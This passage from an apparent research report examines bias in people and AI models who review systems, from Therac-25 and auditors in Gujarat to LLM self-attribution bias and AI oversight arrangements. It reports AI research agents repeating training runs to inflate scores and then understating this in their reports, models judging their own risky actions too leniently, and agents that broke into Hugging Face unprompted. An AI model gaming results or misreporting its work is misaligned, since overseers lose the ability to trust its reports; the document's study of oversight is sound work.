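A further difficulty is that operators often rely on the manufacturer to tell them what has gone wrong elsewhere. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several died. Kroll and colleagues cite it as a case in which people ignored or discounted incidents because they were overconfident in the design and because operators and regulators assessed risks poorly.

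In 1993, the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. After a patient in Tyler, Texas, was injured in March 1986, the manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault and told the hospital that the machine couldn't give an overdose. They also said they knew of no similar accidents, although other hospitals had already reported injuries. The hospital put the machine back into use, and within days it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

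The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then found the fault themselves. It appeared when the operator edited the treatment settings quickly, as an experienced person would. An outside reviewer who was new to the machine might have typed too slowly to trigger it.

This case supports the view that insiders know a system best, but the insiders who solved the problem were its users. They had watched the machine injure two of their patients, while the manufacturer's engineers had a design to defend and believed the design ruled out an overdose. The engineers may have been rationalizing, or they may have trusted a safety analysis that had left out software errors. Neither explanation is needed for the hospital's first decision to resume treatment, since its staff had been told the machine was safe and didn't know about the other accidents.

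### Judging warnings after the event

Readers of these accounts know how each one ends, which makes it hard to judge the people involved fairly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People thought the ending they had been given was more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Knowing the ending also changed which details they considered relevant.

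Vaughan made a similar point about Challenger. The damaged O-rings look like an obvious warning now, but at the time the evidence was mixed, and damage had become so common that people learned little from another report of it.

The same could be true of the alert on 27 June. Suppose OpenAI's staff receive 100 alerts like it every year, and only one comes before a serious break-in. Someone who investigates the break-in will see only that alert and not the other 99. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff received.

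A weak warning can justify pausing. If each pause costs $20,000, pausing for all 100 alerts costs $2 million a year. If a break-in would cost $10 million and a pause would prevent it, the company should pause every time, even though nearly every alert will be a false alarm. The responders could have been right that an attack was unlikely and still have made the wrong decision.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI doesn't depend on hindsight. The two employees sent their emails before the attack, and the responders identified the message board two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already led people to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. But people could know that a model was capable of an attack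 without expecting it to launch one that nobody asked for.

Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But during its investigation, the company made its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that had led to this attack. The monitors' success on the same attack is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

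Investigators could test the decision on 27 June more fairly by hiding the outcome from the people judging it. They could mix the information the responders had with similar files from tests that ended harmlessly, and ask on-call engineers at other companies which tests they would stop. If most let the ExploitGym run continue, OpenAI's staff probably made an ordinary judgment that turned out badly. If most stopped it, investigators would have a reason to look for causes specific to OpenAI, such as its routines, its deadlines or its staff's commitment to the test.

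## Whether AI models judge their own work fairly

Engineers would need days to read a large set of such files, but an AI model could read them in minutes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) calls one language model checking another's output "a default instrument of AI oversight". The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack also used this method, with a model that had powered some of the agents they were studying. A model might seem immune to self-justification because it has no salary or reputation to protect.

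### The same action in two places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, a model wrote a fix for a software problem and then rated how correct the fix was. In others, it rated the security risk of flawed code, or the risk of actions such as emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, it appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, so nothing implied that the model had produced it. In the other versions, it appeared on the model's side of the conversation, and the model rated it either in the same reply or when the user asked afterwards. The researchers call it self-attribution bias when a model rates an action more favourably in these versions than in the baseline.

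Ratings of software fixes can be checked against the software's tests, which each fix either passes or fails. In the baseline, the AUROC (the chance that a working fix gets a higher rating than a broken one) was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the user asked for the rating afterwards and to 0.89 when the model gave it in the same reply. The bias raised ratings more for broken fixes, where a fair rating mattered most, than for working ones.

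In one of the security tests, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when it appeared to have just disclosed the document itself. Reversals from low to high risk were five to ten times rarer.

An experiment that showed two groups the same file, but made only one responsible for the decision, would settle the question about the hospital's committee. The test of the models is close to that experiment and better in one way, because the same judge can be in both groups without remembering the first. The models recognized the danger in a new conversation, so they weren't simply ignorant of it.

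#### Why fresh work gets the most lenient rating

The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. When the researchers put another model's code into the judge's side of the conversation, the bias often disappeared, and in the test of software fixes the AUROC stayed at 0.99. So the format of the question can't fully explain the bias. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognize their own work in some way, and that producing it acts as a commitment.

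A simpler possibility is that language models are trained to continue text coherently, and a high risk rating would be less coherent after text that shows the model taking the action. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Giving a model more room to reason before answering didn't consistently reduce the bias.

A company that tests its reviewing model on stored examples written by people or other models could miss the problem. It would measure an AUROC of 0.99 in testing but get 0.89 in use.

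The tasks were short and simple, and not every model showed the bias in every task. In a side test, the models judged the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written. When the conversation implied that an essay was the model's own, seven of the ten models became harsher on average. The bias may not be equally large in long, realistic projects.

### Escalation in a language model

Reviewers also have to decide whether to continue a project after bad news. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials based on Staw's case of the two company divisions, all with one OpenAI model, o4-mini.

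In the first 2,000 trials, the model either chose which division to fund or learned that a predecessor had chosen. After bad news, it gave the chosen division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the choice itself, and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Staw's students had given about $13 million when they were responsible for choosing the failing division. After good news, the model gave about $14 million either way. It mostly followed performance, and was slightly stricter with a failing division it had chosen itself.

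This result may not show how the model would treat an unfamiliar project. Staw's experiment is famous, and o4-mini's training data probably included descriptions of it and its lesson. The researchers also told the responsible model that its job depended on sound judgment, which could have made it more careful.

In another 2,000 trials, the model advised an executive who had made the first choice. It never endorsed a plan to put more money into the chosen division after bad news. But it endorsed 86% of plans to move money away from a recovering division, which is odd advice and makes this part of the study hard to interpret.

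The results changed when two models exchanged three rounds of messages about the decision after bad news. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. A hospital that added a second AI reviewer as a safeguard might therefore make its AI more likely to stick with a decision despite bad news.

That gap needs replication before anyone relies on it, because the reported averages are inconsistent. The paper reports that the share of money going to consumer products averaged 46% in the unequal pairs, 99% in the equal pairs and 49% overall. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73%.

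In the last 2,000 trials, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than two decades. The executive had stock options that depended on the division, a job at risk, and a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

Barkett and colleagues ran no comparison without these pressures, so the trials can't show which of them mattered. A real executive in this position would also have selfish reasons to preserve the division, and the model may have portrayed such a person accurately. Its behavior looks more like a response to career incentives than self-justification. That still matters in practice, because companies often give AI agents roles, and a role can bring loyalties with it.

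### Attitudes after an essay

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o with a version of the essay experiments used to study dissonance. The team included Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of the critics of the large 2024 replication. In the main study of 900 trials, GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a comparison essay. The researchers either told it which essay to write or said it could choose freely but hinted at which one they needed. They then asked it to set the essay aside and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable.

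| Essay | Under orders | By "choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Comparison | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Essays written under orders moved the ratings about three-quarters as far as essays written by choice, with both measured against the comparison essays. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's presence in the conversation could explain much of the shift. But they argue that it can't explain the extra effect of choice, which remained when they adjusted for essay quality. They also say it is still unknown how closely this reflects the mechanism in humans.

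Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first, smaller study three times, but sometimes supplied the essay themselves. GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essay whether the model or the researchers had written it. A model that hasn't written anything has nothing to justify, so dissonance isn't needed to explain the basic shift. But Cummins and colleagues didn't vary whether the model was given a choice, so they can only suggest that offering one affects its answers in the same way as many other small changes in wording.

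In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidate the criticism.

The replication with 4,898 students found almost no extra effect of choice, so GPT-4o fit the textbook account of human behavior better than the students did. It may have learned the pattern from decades of psychology papers, though the experiment doesn't test this.

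### Research reports that claim too much

AI models also write reports on their own research, and some of these reports are misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a way of training AI models. The better of the two achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen.

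Both models repeated nearly identical training runs when they got stuck, so that a lucky run would make a useless method look better. Fable 5's report mentioned this only in passing, and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention it at all. Both reports also made the methods sound more original than they were.

The records of the models' work show that both had recognized the repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. That is closer to concealment than to the rationalization a reader might suspect from the reports alone, although Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

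Poor judgment can lead to a similar result without any concealment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, agents spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering but misjudged what counts as publishable research, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the agents' papers.

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in Epoch's test by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorized, and its report didn't mention the source. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes misdescribed its own solutions in material ways.

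### Human mechanism or similar output

None of these experiments shows that a model feels discomfort, but self-perception theory doesn't require it. A model that infers what it thinks from its own earlier words would fit that theory quite well. However, the essays that Cummins and colleagues supplied had the same kind of effect as the model's own, so the code ratings are better evidence that authorship matters. In those ratings, the content was identical in both conditions and only its apparent source changed.

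A model that rates its own risky actions too leniently is a poor judge of them, whether or not anything in it resembles a motive. For a hospital choosing a reviewer, the leniency matters more than its cause.

The mechanism matters more for choosing a remedy. If a human reviewer is defending an earlier decision, the organisation may have to find someone else, because it can't make that person forget the decision. If the reviewer is a model, the organisation can open a new conversation instead. There is little reason to expect that removing career consequences would help a model, unless its instructions have given it a career.

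### What makes an AI reviewer fairer

The easiest remedy is to start a new conversation, which Khullar and colleagues found mostly avoided self-attribution bias. A hospital that uses an AI assistant to write an incident report should therefore start a new conversation to ask whether the report is fair. But the new conversation uses the same model, so gaps in the model's knowledge will still cause it to miss problems.

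#### Hiding the author

Removing names seems to help too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose sets of ingredients for a story and then score the sets. Using ingredients instead of finished stories removed any clues from writing style. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own sets after the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same scores.

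Labels changed the scores of sets that the judge had previously rated about equally. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 out of 7, and sets labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, whether or not the label was true. Khullar and colleagues had found that stating the author made little difference, with average ratings typically staying within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The 0.4-point gap here is similar in size.

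Removing the name from an answer may not hide who wrote it, because models can recognize their own style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, asked five models to compare answers to reading-comprehension questions. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. But when the judge reworded its rival's answer so that both had the same style, the preference grew stronger. With the styles matched, the judge picked the answer it agreed with, a bias that anonymity cannot remove.

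Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers comes from not knowing which answer is right. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 40% of the time, and another model's wrong answer to a right one 36% of the time. Authorship then accounts for only four of the 40 percentage points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues made this comparison across 16 models in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) and found that such uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

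In one test, the remaining bias was close to zero in three small models but about 12 percentage points in a much larger model from the same family. The criticism also doesn't apply to the main result on self-attribution, because the same judge rated the same action both times.

#### Using a different model

A different model has no earlier work of its own to defend and may have information that the first model lacks, but it may also make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was higher among the most accurate leading models, even when they came from different companies.

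Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their errors were independent, 1% of the faults would get past both reviewers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.21, the second reviewer would still be useful, but about 2.9% of the faults would get past both, nearly three times as many.

Choosing a model from another company helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among models with the same developer or underlying design, and also among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that similarity rises with capability, and warns that even a different type of architecture may not provide enough variety. Hossain and colleagues note that companies often train and evaluate their models in similar ways.

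Reading models' internal activity doesn't solve this either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared models' written verdicts with verdicts that researchers extracted from their internal activity. The extracted verdicts were more accurate, so two models wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims instead of 13.3%. But the errors in the extracted verdicts were at least as correlated between models as those in the written ones, and harder to detect.

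#### Checking by hand

People can find errors that all the models share if they check some cases on which the models agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and identify shared mistakes. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. If a model will review its own work, the examples should include actions it has just produced, because older examples written by others can make it look fairer than it is.

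Epoch's researchers had to check every result, using the records as well as the reports. They could do this for a few projects, but it would not be possible for millions of automated decisions.

A small random sample is likely to catch common errors but not rare ones. Suppose 2% of an AI reviewer's approvals are wrong, and a doctor rechecks 100 of them at random. If the doctor recognizes every mistake, the chance of finding at least one is 87%. If only one approval in a thousand is wrong, the chance is less than 10%, so finding no mistakes in the sample is weak evidence that there is no fatal error among the rest.

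## Who should run deployment reviews and incident evaluations

The hospital's committee can't forget that it chose the risk-scoring system, whereas an AI model can start a new conversation with no memory of its earlier choices. The hospital therefore has to decide whether someone else should evaluate the system.

The committee could keep the job, or the hospital could give it to staff who had no part in the decision. The hospital could also hire an outside auditor, or a regulator could choose and pay one. After a death, a public investigator with legal powers might take over.

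| Who judges | Bias this removes | Bias this leaves | Knowledge this loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team itself | None | Commitment to its earlier choices, career incentives | None |
| A separate internal team | The need to defend its own decision | Loyalty to the employer, shared routines | Daily experience of the system |
| An outside auditor paid by the company | Any part in the decision, most shared routines | The wish to keep a client | Undocumented history, and anything the company withholds |
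| An auditor assigned and paid by a third party | Dependence on the company for work | Sympathy that grows through contact, assumptions common in the industry | The same, and perhaps some of the staff's cooperation |
| A public investigator | Commercial dependence | Hindsight, political pressure | Technical skill, and candour from staff who fear blame |

A contract or law can reduce the losses in the last column by giving outsiders the logs and the right to question staff, but it is harder to write a contract that removes a bias.

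The evidence for a separate internal team comes mostly from finance. For example, defaults fell at the bank whose risk department had to approve risky loans. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at a single credit rating agency. The surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so a company may be able to reduce bias without outside reviewers. But the study covered only one agency, and the surveillance team may simply have used better methods.

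### Auditors whom the company pays

The best experiment on outside auditors took place in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent their findings to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict, since the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

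In practice, the plants were buying good results. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, which for most plants was less than the researchers' estimated cost of a proper audit. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, and auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

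Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. The reforms reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group. Those plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

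The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. A regulator that assigned auditors to AI companies but never rechecked their work would copy only part of what succeeded. Gujarat's old three-year limit also shows that rotation can fail. A new auditor there had the same reason to please the plant as the old one, whereas in the Argentine bank an officer's successor could expose a false rating.

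#### Dishonest auditors and sincere ones

The Gujarat auditors were mostly lying rather than rationalizing. They could report accurately when it paid to do so, and many of their false readings were just below the legal limit. Incentives work well against lying. Suppose a false report keeps a contract worth $50,000 and the regulator rechecks one report in five. Lying becomes unprofitable if an auditor who gets caught loses more than $250,000, for instance by losing the right to work.

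The same penalty has little effect on an auditor who sincerely believes the favourable answer. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave people the same information about a company for sale and assigned them roles, such as auditor for the buyer or for the seller. People's valuations favoured the side they had been assigned to, even when they reported privately and could earn money for accuracy, which suggests that they believed their own valuations.

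These people had played their roles only briefly. A professional auditor has more training and a reputation to protect, but may also have spent years with a client. If a regulator assigns and pays the auditor, the auditor has less reason to flatter the company, but could still spend months working beside its engineers and come to see the system as they do.

Pollution readings are also easier to verify than most judgments about AI, because a second person can measure the same chimney a week later. Nobody can measure the chance that the hospital's system has a fault that hasn't yet appeared. A regulator could recheck the parts of an AI audit that have a definite answer, such as the number of patients who collapsed after a low score. For the rest, it could give several auditors the same file and see how much their estimates differ.

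The regulator could also test the auditor by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. This would be dangerous in a chemical plant but fairly easy with software. The regulator could give the auditor a test copy of the hospital's system that ignores one type of sensor, and see whether the audit finds the problem.

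### Why air-accident investigators are separate

A regulator can also have decisions to defend. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and writes the safety rules. When a plane crashes, the cause may be a design the FAA approved or a rule it failed to write.

A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), therefore investigates. Congress created the board in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Congress cut those ties in a 1974 law, reasoning that the board might have to criticize other agencies and their officials.

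The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't ground an aircraft type or rewrite a rule. Those are jobs for the FAA. Because the board doesn't have these powers, its investigators rarely have to judge their own earlier decisions. The Department of Transportation must respond formally to the board's recommendations, even those it rejects.

The board still draws on insiders' knowledge through what it calls the party system. It invites organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to send technical experts, who help collect and interpret the facts. It excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties can propose conclusions, but the board decides the cause without them.

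At the end of the 1990s, a RAND Corporation study commissioned by the NTSB warned that the parties to its investigations often expect lawsuits over the accident, which gives them an interest in the findings. If only the manufacturer understands a component, the board may also depend on the manufacturer to explain why it failed.

An AI investigator would face this problem more often, because the developer usually has the only copies of the model and its logs. Including operators as parties would help, since hospital staff, not the manufacturer, traced the Therac-25 fault.

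In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) calls on the US government to examine the systemic failures behind such agents, to inform meaningful regulation. The emphasis on systems is sensible, since an inquiry that looked only for an engineer to blame would miss problems like the blocked information at NASA. But a national body could investigate only a few serious events. The organisations involved would still have to review most missed patients and minor faults themselves.

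### What makes reviewers more careful

Organizations can also change how reviewers are held accountable. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds make people think more self-critically. As in Tetlock's own experiments, people need to know in advance that they will have to explain their opinion. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached their judgment than about the result. People also shouldn't know what the audience thinks, or they may just agree with it.

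If everyone at the hospital knows that the director loves the system, requiring the committee to justify itself to the director fails this last condition.

Judging people by outcomes also works badly when failures are rare. Suppose ten committees carelessly approve systems that each have a 10% chance of a serious fault. On average, nine of the ten will look like good judges. Reviewing how they reached their decisions could expose the carelessness in all ten. But holding people accountable for their process is unlikely to be enough, because later researchers twice failed to replicate the finding that it reduces escalation.

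#### Real and assigned dissent

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the majority whatever they think themselves. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this with real disagreement in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for their original view.

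People may take an argument less seriously when they know the speaker has to make it. A committee that has answered a devil's advocate may also feel it has considered the other side. The experiments measured people's ideas and solutions, so they don't show that real dissent makes risk estimates more accurate.

One suggestion for the hospital is to put the nurse who reported the collapsed patient on the review, instead of asking a supporter of the system to play the sceptic. She would need protection from retaliation, and others would have to be free to disagree with her, because she may be sincere and still be wrong.

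### Can opposite biases cancel?

Barrett and colleagues propose a more organised form of dissent for safety cases, in which challengers look for "defeaters", or information that casts doubt on any part of the argument. One defeater might be that the developer tested a model's hacking skill on tasks unlikely to bring out the dangerous ability.

The company first chooses a team with varied expertise. The team searches its own case for weaknesses, partly by imagining that it has failed and asking what the most likely reason would be. Experts from elsewhere in the company then challenge the case, followed by outsiders such as evaluation groups, government agencies or independent researchers. The developers revise the case after each round of criticism and record any doubts they can't resolve.

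Barrett and colleagues argue that the challengers will be biased in the opposite direction, so the biases will cancel out or at least substantially correct each other. They compare the process to a trial, in which neither the defence lawyer nor the prosecutor has to be impartial.

Opposing biases cancel completely only if they are equally large and carry equal weight. Suppose the true chance of a serious fault is 20% and the developers put it at 10%. If the challengers say 30%, the average is 20%, which is correct. If they say 60%, the average is 35%, and if they timidly say 12%, it is 11%. The two roles don't make the biases equal. For example, a developer may have fifty engineers working on a safety case for months, while the challengers get a week.

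The two sides can also make the same mistake. If both assume that agents in separate tests can't communicate, neither will ask what happens when they do.

In a trial, a judge or jury decides who is right, and the prosecution has to disclose evidence that helps the defence. The proposed process, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, has neither safeguard. The developers revise their own case in response to the objections, and executives then decide whether to release the model, so the company more or less judges itself.

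Evidence from bargaining suggests that opponents don't reliably converge without a judge. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate compensation for an injured motorcyclist. Both sides read the same file and predicted what a real judge had awarded. People on the injured man's side predicted larger awards than their opponents did. When people learned their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

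Deployment reviews might improve, with little extra work, if the people who will judge a safety case read the raw test results and wrote down an estimate of the risk before seeing the developer's argument or the challengers' reply.

Barrett and colleagues also cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers discovered could launch by accident. Someone involved in the review partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is good evidence for using outsiders, but it doesn't show that two opposite biases cancelled out, since the reviewers may have succeeded by being less biased.

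The proposal is still useful, because challengers don't need to be impartial to find a real flaw. If one says that nobody tested the system on children, anyone can check whether that is true. Comparing the challengers' lists can also help estimate how many flaws they missed. Suppose two challengers work separately, and one finds ten flaws and the other eight, with four on both lists. The second challenger found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If the second challenger found the same share of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the two have found 14, so about six remain. The real number is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one person to find are usually hard for the other too.

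### Independence without access

An independent reviewer who knows little about the system can be less accurate than a biased insider, as an invented example shows. The example gives risk in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) because a constant bias in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor at any level of risk.

Suppose the insider's estimates are too low by 0.8 on average, which puts the odds of a fault at less than half their true value. The estimates also vary randomly around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation, so the insider's is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

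An outsider has no bias but sees only a summary of the tests, so their estimates have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a mean squared error of 1.00. If the true risk is 20%, the insider will typically say about 10%, while the outsider could easily say anything from 8% to 40%.

Now suppose the company gives the outsider full access, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.6.

| Who makes the estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
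|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Outsider with poor access | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Outsider with full access | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Average of the insider and the outsider with full access | −0.4 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The average does best, even though it includes a biased estimate, because the insider's estimates vary less and the two people's random errors partly offset each other. The last figure assumes that those errors are independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both people relied on the same faulty test, the mean squared error of the average would be 0.35, only slightly lower than the outsider's.

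The outsider could also absorb some of the insider's bias. If the outsider picked up half of it after months in the same office, the outsider's error would rise from 0.36 to 0.52, and the error of the average would rise to 0.49. The company would still do better with the average than with the insider alone.

Asking more insiders helps much less. The average of ten insiders with the same bias would have an error of about 0.66, because averaging reduces random errors but not the shared bias. A large internal committee can therefore produce a very consistent estimate that is much too low.

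The ranking depends on the numbers. If the insider's bias were 1.0 instead of 0.8, even the outsider with poor access would do better than the insider. Mean squared error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, whereas a hospital may consider it much worse to miss a dangerous fault than to delay a safe system. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers, so a company can't use the example to decide how much weight to give its own staff. But the example shows why a reviewer's access deserves as much attention as their independence.

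### Who controls reviews today

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

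In December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their board committees will also aim to meet by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies can also choose their auditors a month before they must have any standards for them to check.

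The auditor's task is narrow. The accord's text, which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for assessments of whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A control can work as intended and still be inadequate. For example, the hospital's system might reliably sound an alarm whenever a sensor fails but miss patients whose sensors work.

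Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships, use defined criteria and have their own work reviewed. Her company sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in the outcome, but the gaps she identifies are real. Her proposals would help readers judge an audit, but they wouldn't stop the company under review from choosing and paying its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

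#### The EU and California

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to let qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. The developer normally chooses the evaluator. Independent testing isn't required if, for example, the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

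The European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and, if necessary, restrict its sale. This is closer to the reformed system in Gujarat, because the company doesn't choose who investigates it. But the Commission is meant to use this power when a company's information is insufficient or there are signs of a serious risk, so these evaluations don't replace routine review.

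A hospital's risk-scoring system would usually fall under the EU's medical device rules as well. A private certification firm assesses most such software before it goes on sale. National authorities license these firms, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the firm that assesses its product, much as in Gujarat before the experiment.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, which should make concealment harder.

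The developer makes the first judgment about whether an event counts as an incident under the law. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could sincerely dispute whether an event meets each of these conditions. The law doesn't provide for an independent investigator after a report.

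#### OpenAI's review stages

Under rules OpenAI published in November 2026, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. OpenAI also uses safety cases to support these decisions.

Technical risk aside, it is a good idea to review a model before staff use it. Once engineers rely on a model every day, they become its operators, and withdrawing it would disrupt their own work. If the review waits until public release, the people asked to judge the model will already depend on it.

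OpenAI still runs these reviews. The embedded outside assessors see more than most past evaluators have, but OpenAI invited them and decides what they can access. Greater access can also come with tighter limits on publication, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's research.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Who can limit the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company, as the auditor's client | The company and auditor, when they agree the scope |
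| EU code of practice | The developer | Normally the developer | The developer, within the code's requirements on access |
| European Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, within its legal powers |
| California incident report | Nobody, as the developer reports on itself | The developer pays for any inquiry of its own | The developer, by deciding whether the event counts |
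| OpenAI's review stages | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Only the Commission's own evaluations take all three choices away from the developer.

### Dividing the work

A company can split a review between insiders and outsiders, asking insiders for the facts and outsiders for the judgment, as the NTSB tries to do. Deployment reviews and incident evaluations need to divide the work differently, because a deployment review comes before a planned decision and an incident evaluation starts after something has gone wrong.

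| Role | Deployment review | Incident evaluation |
|---|---|---|
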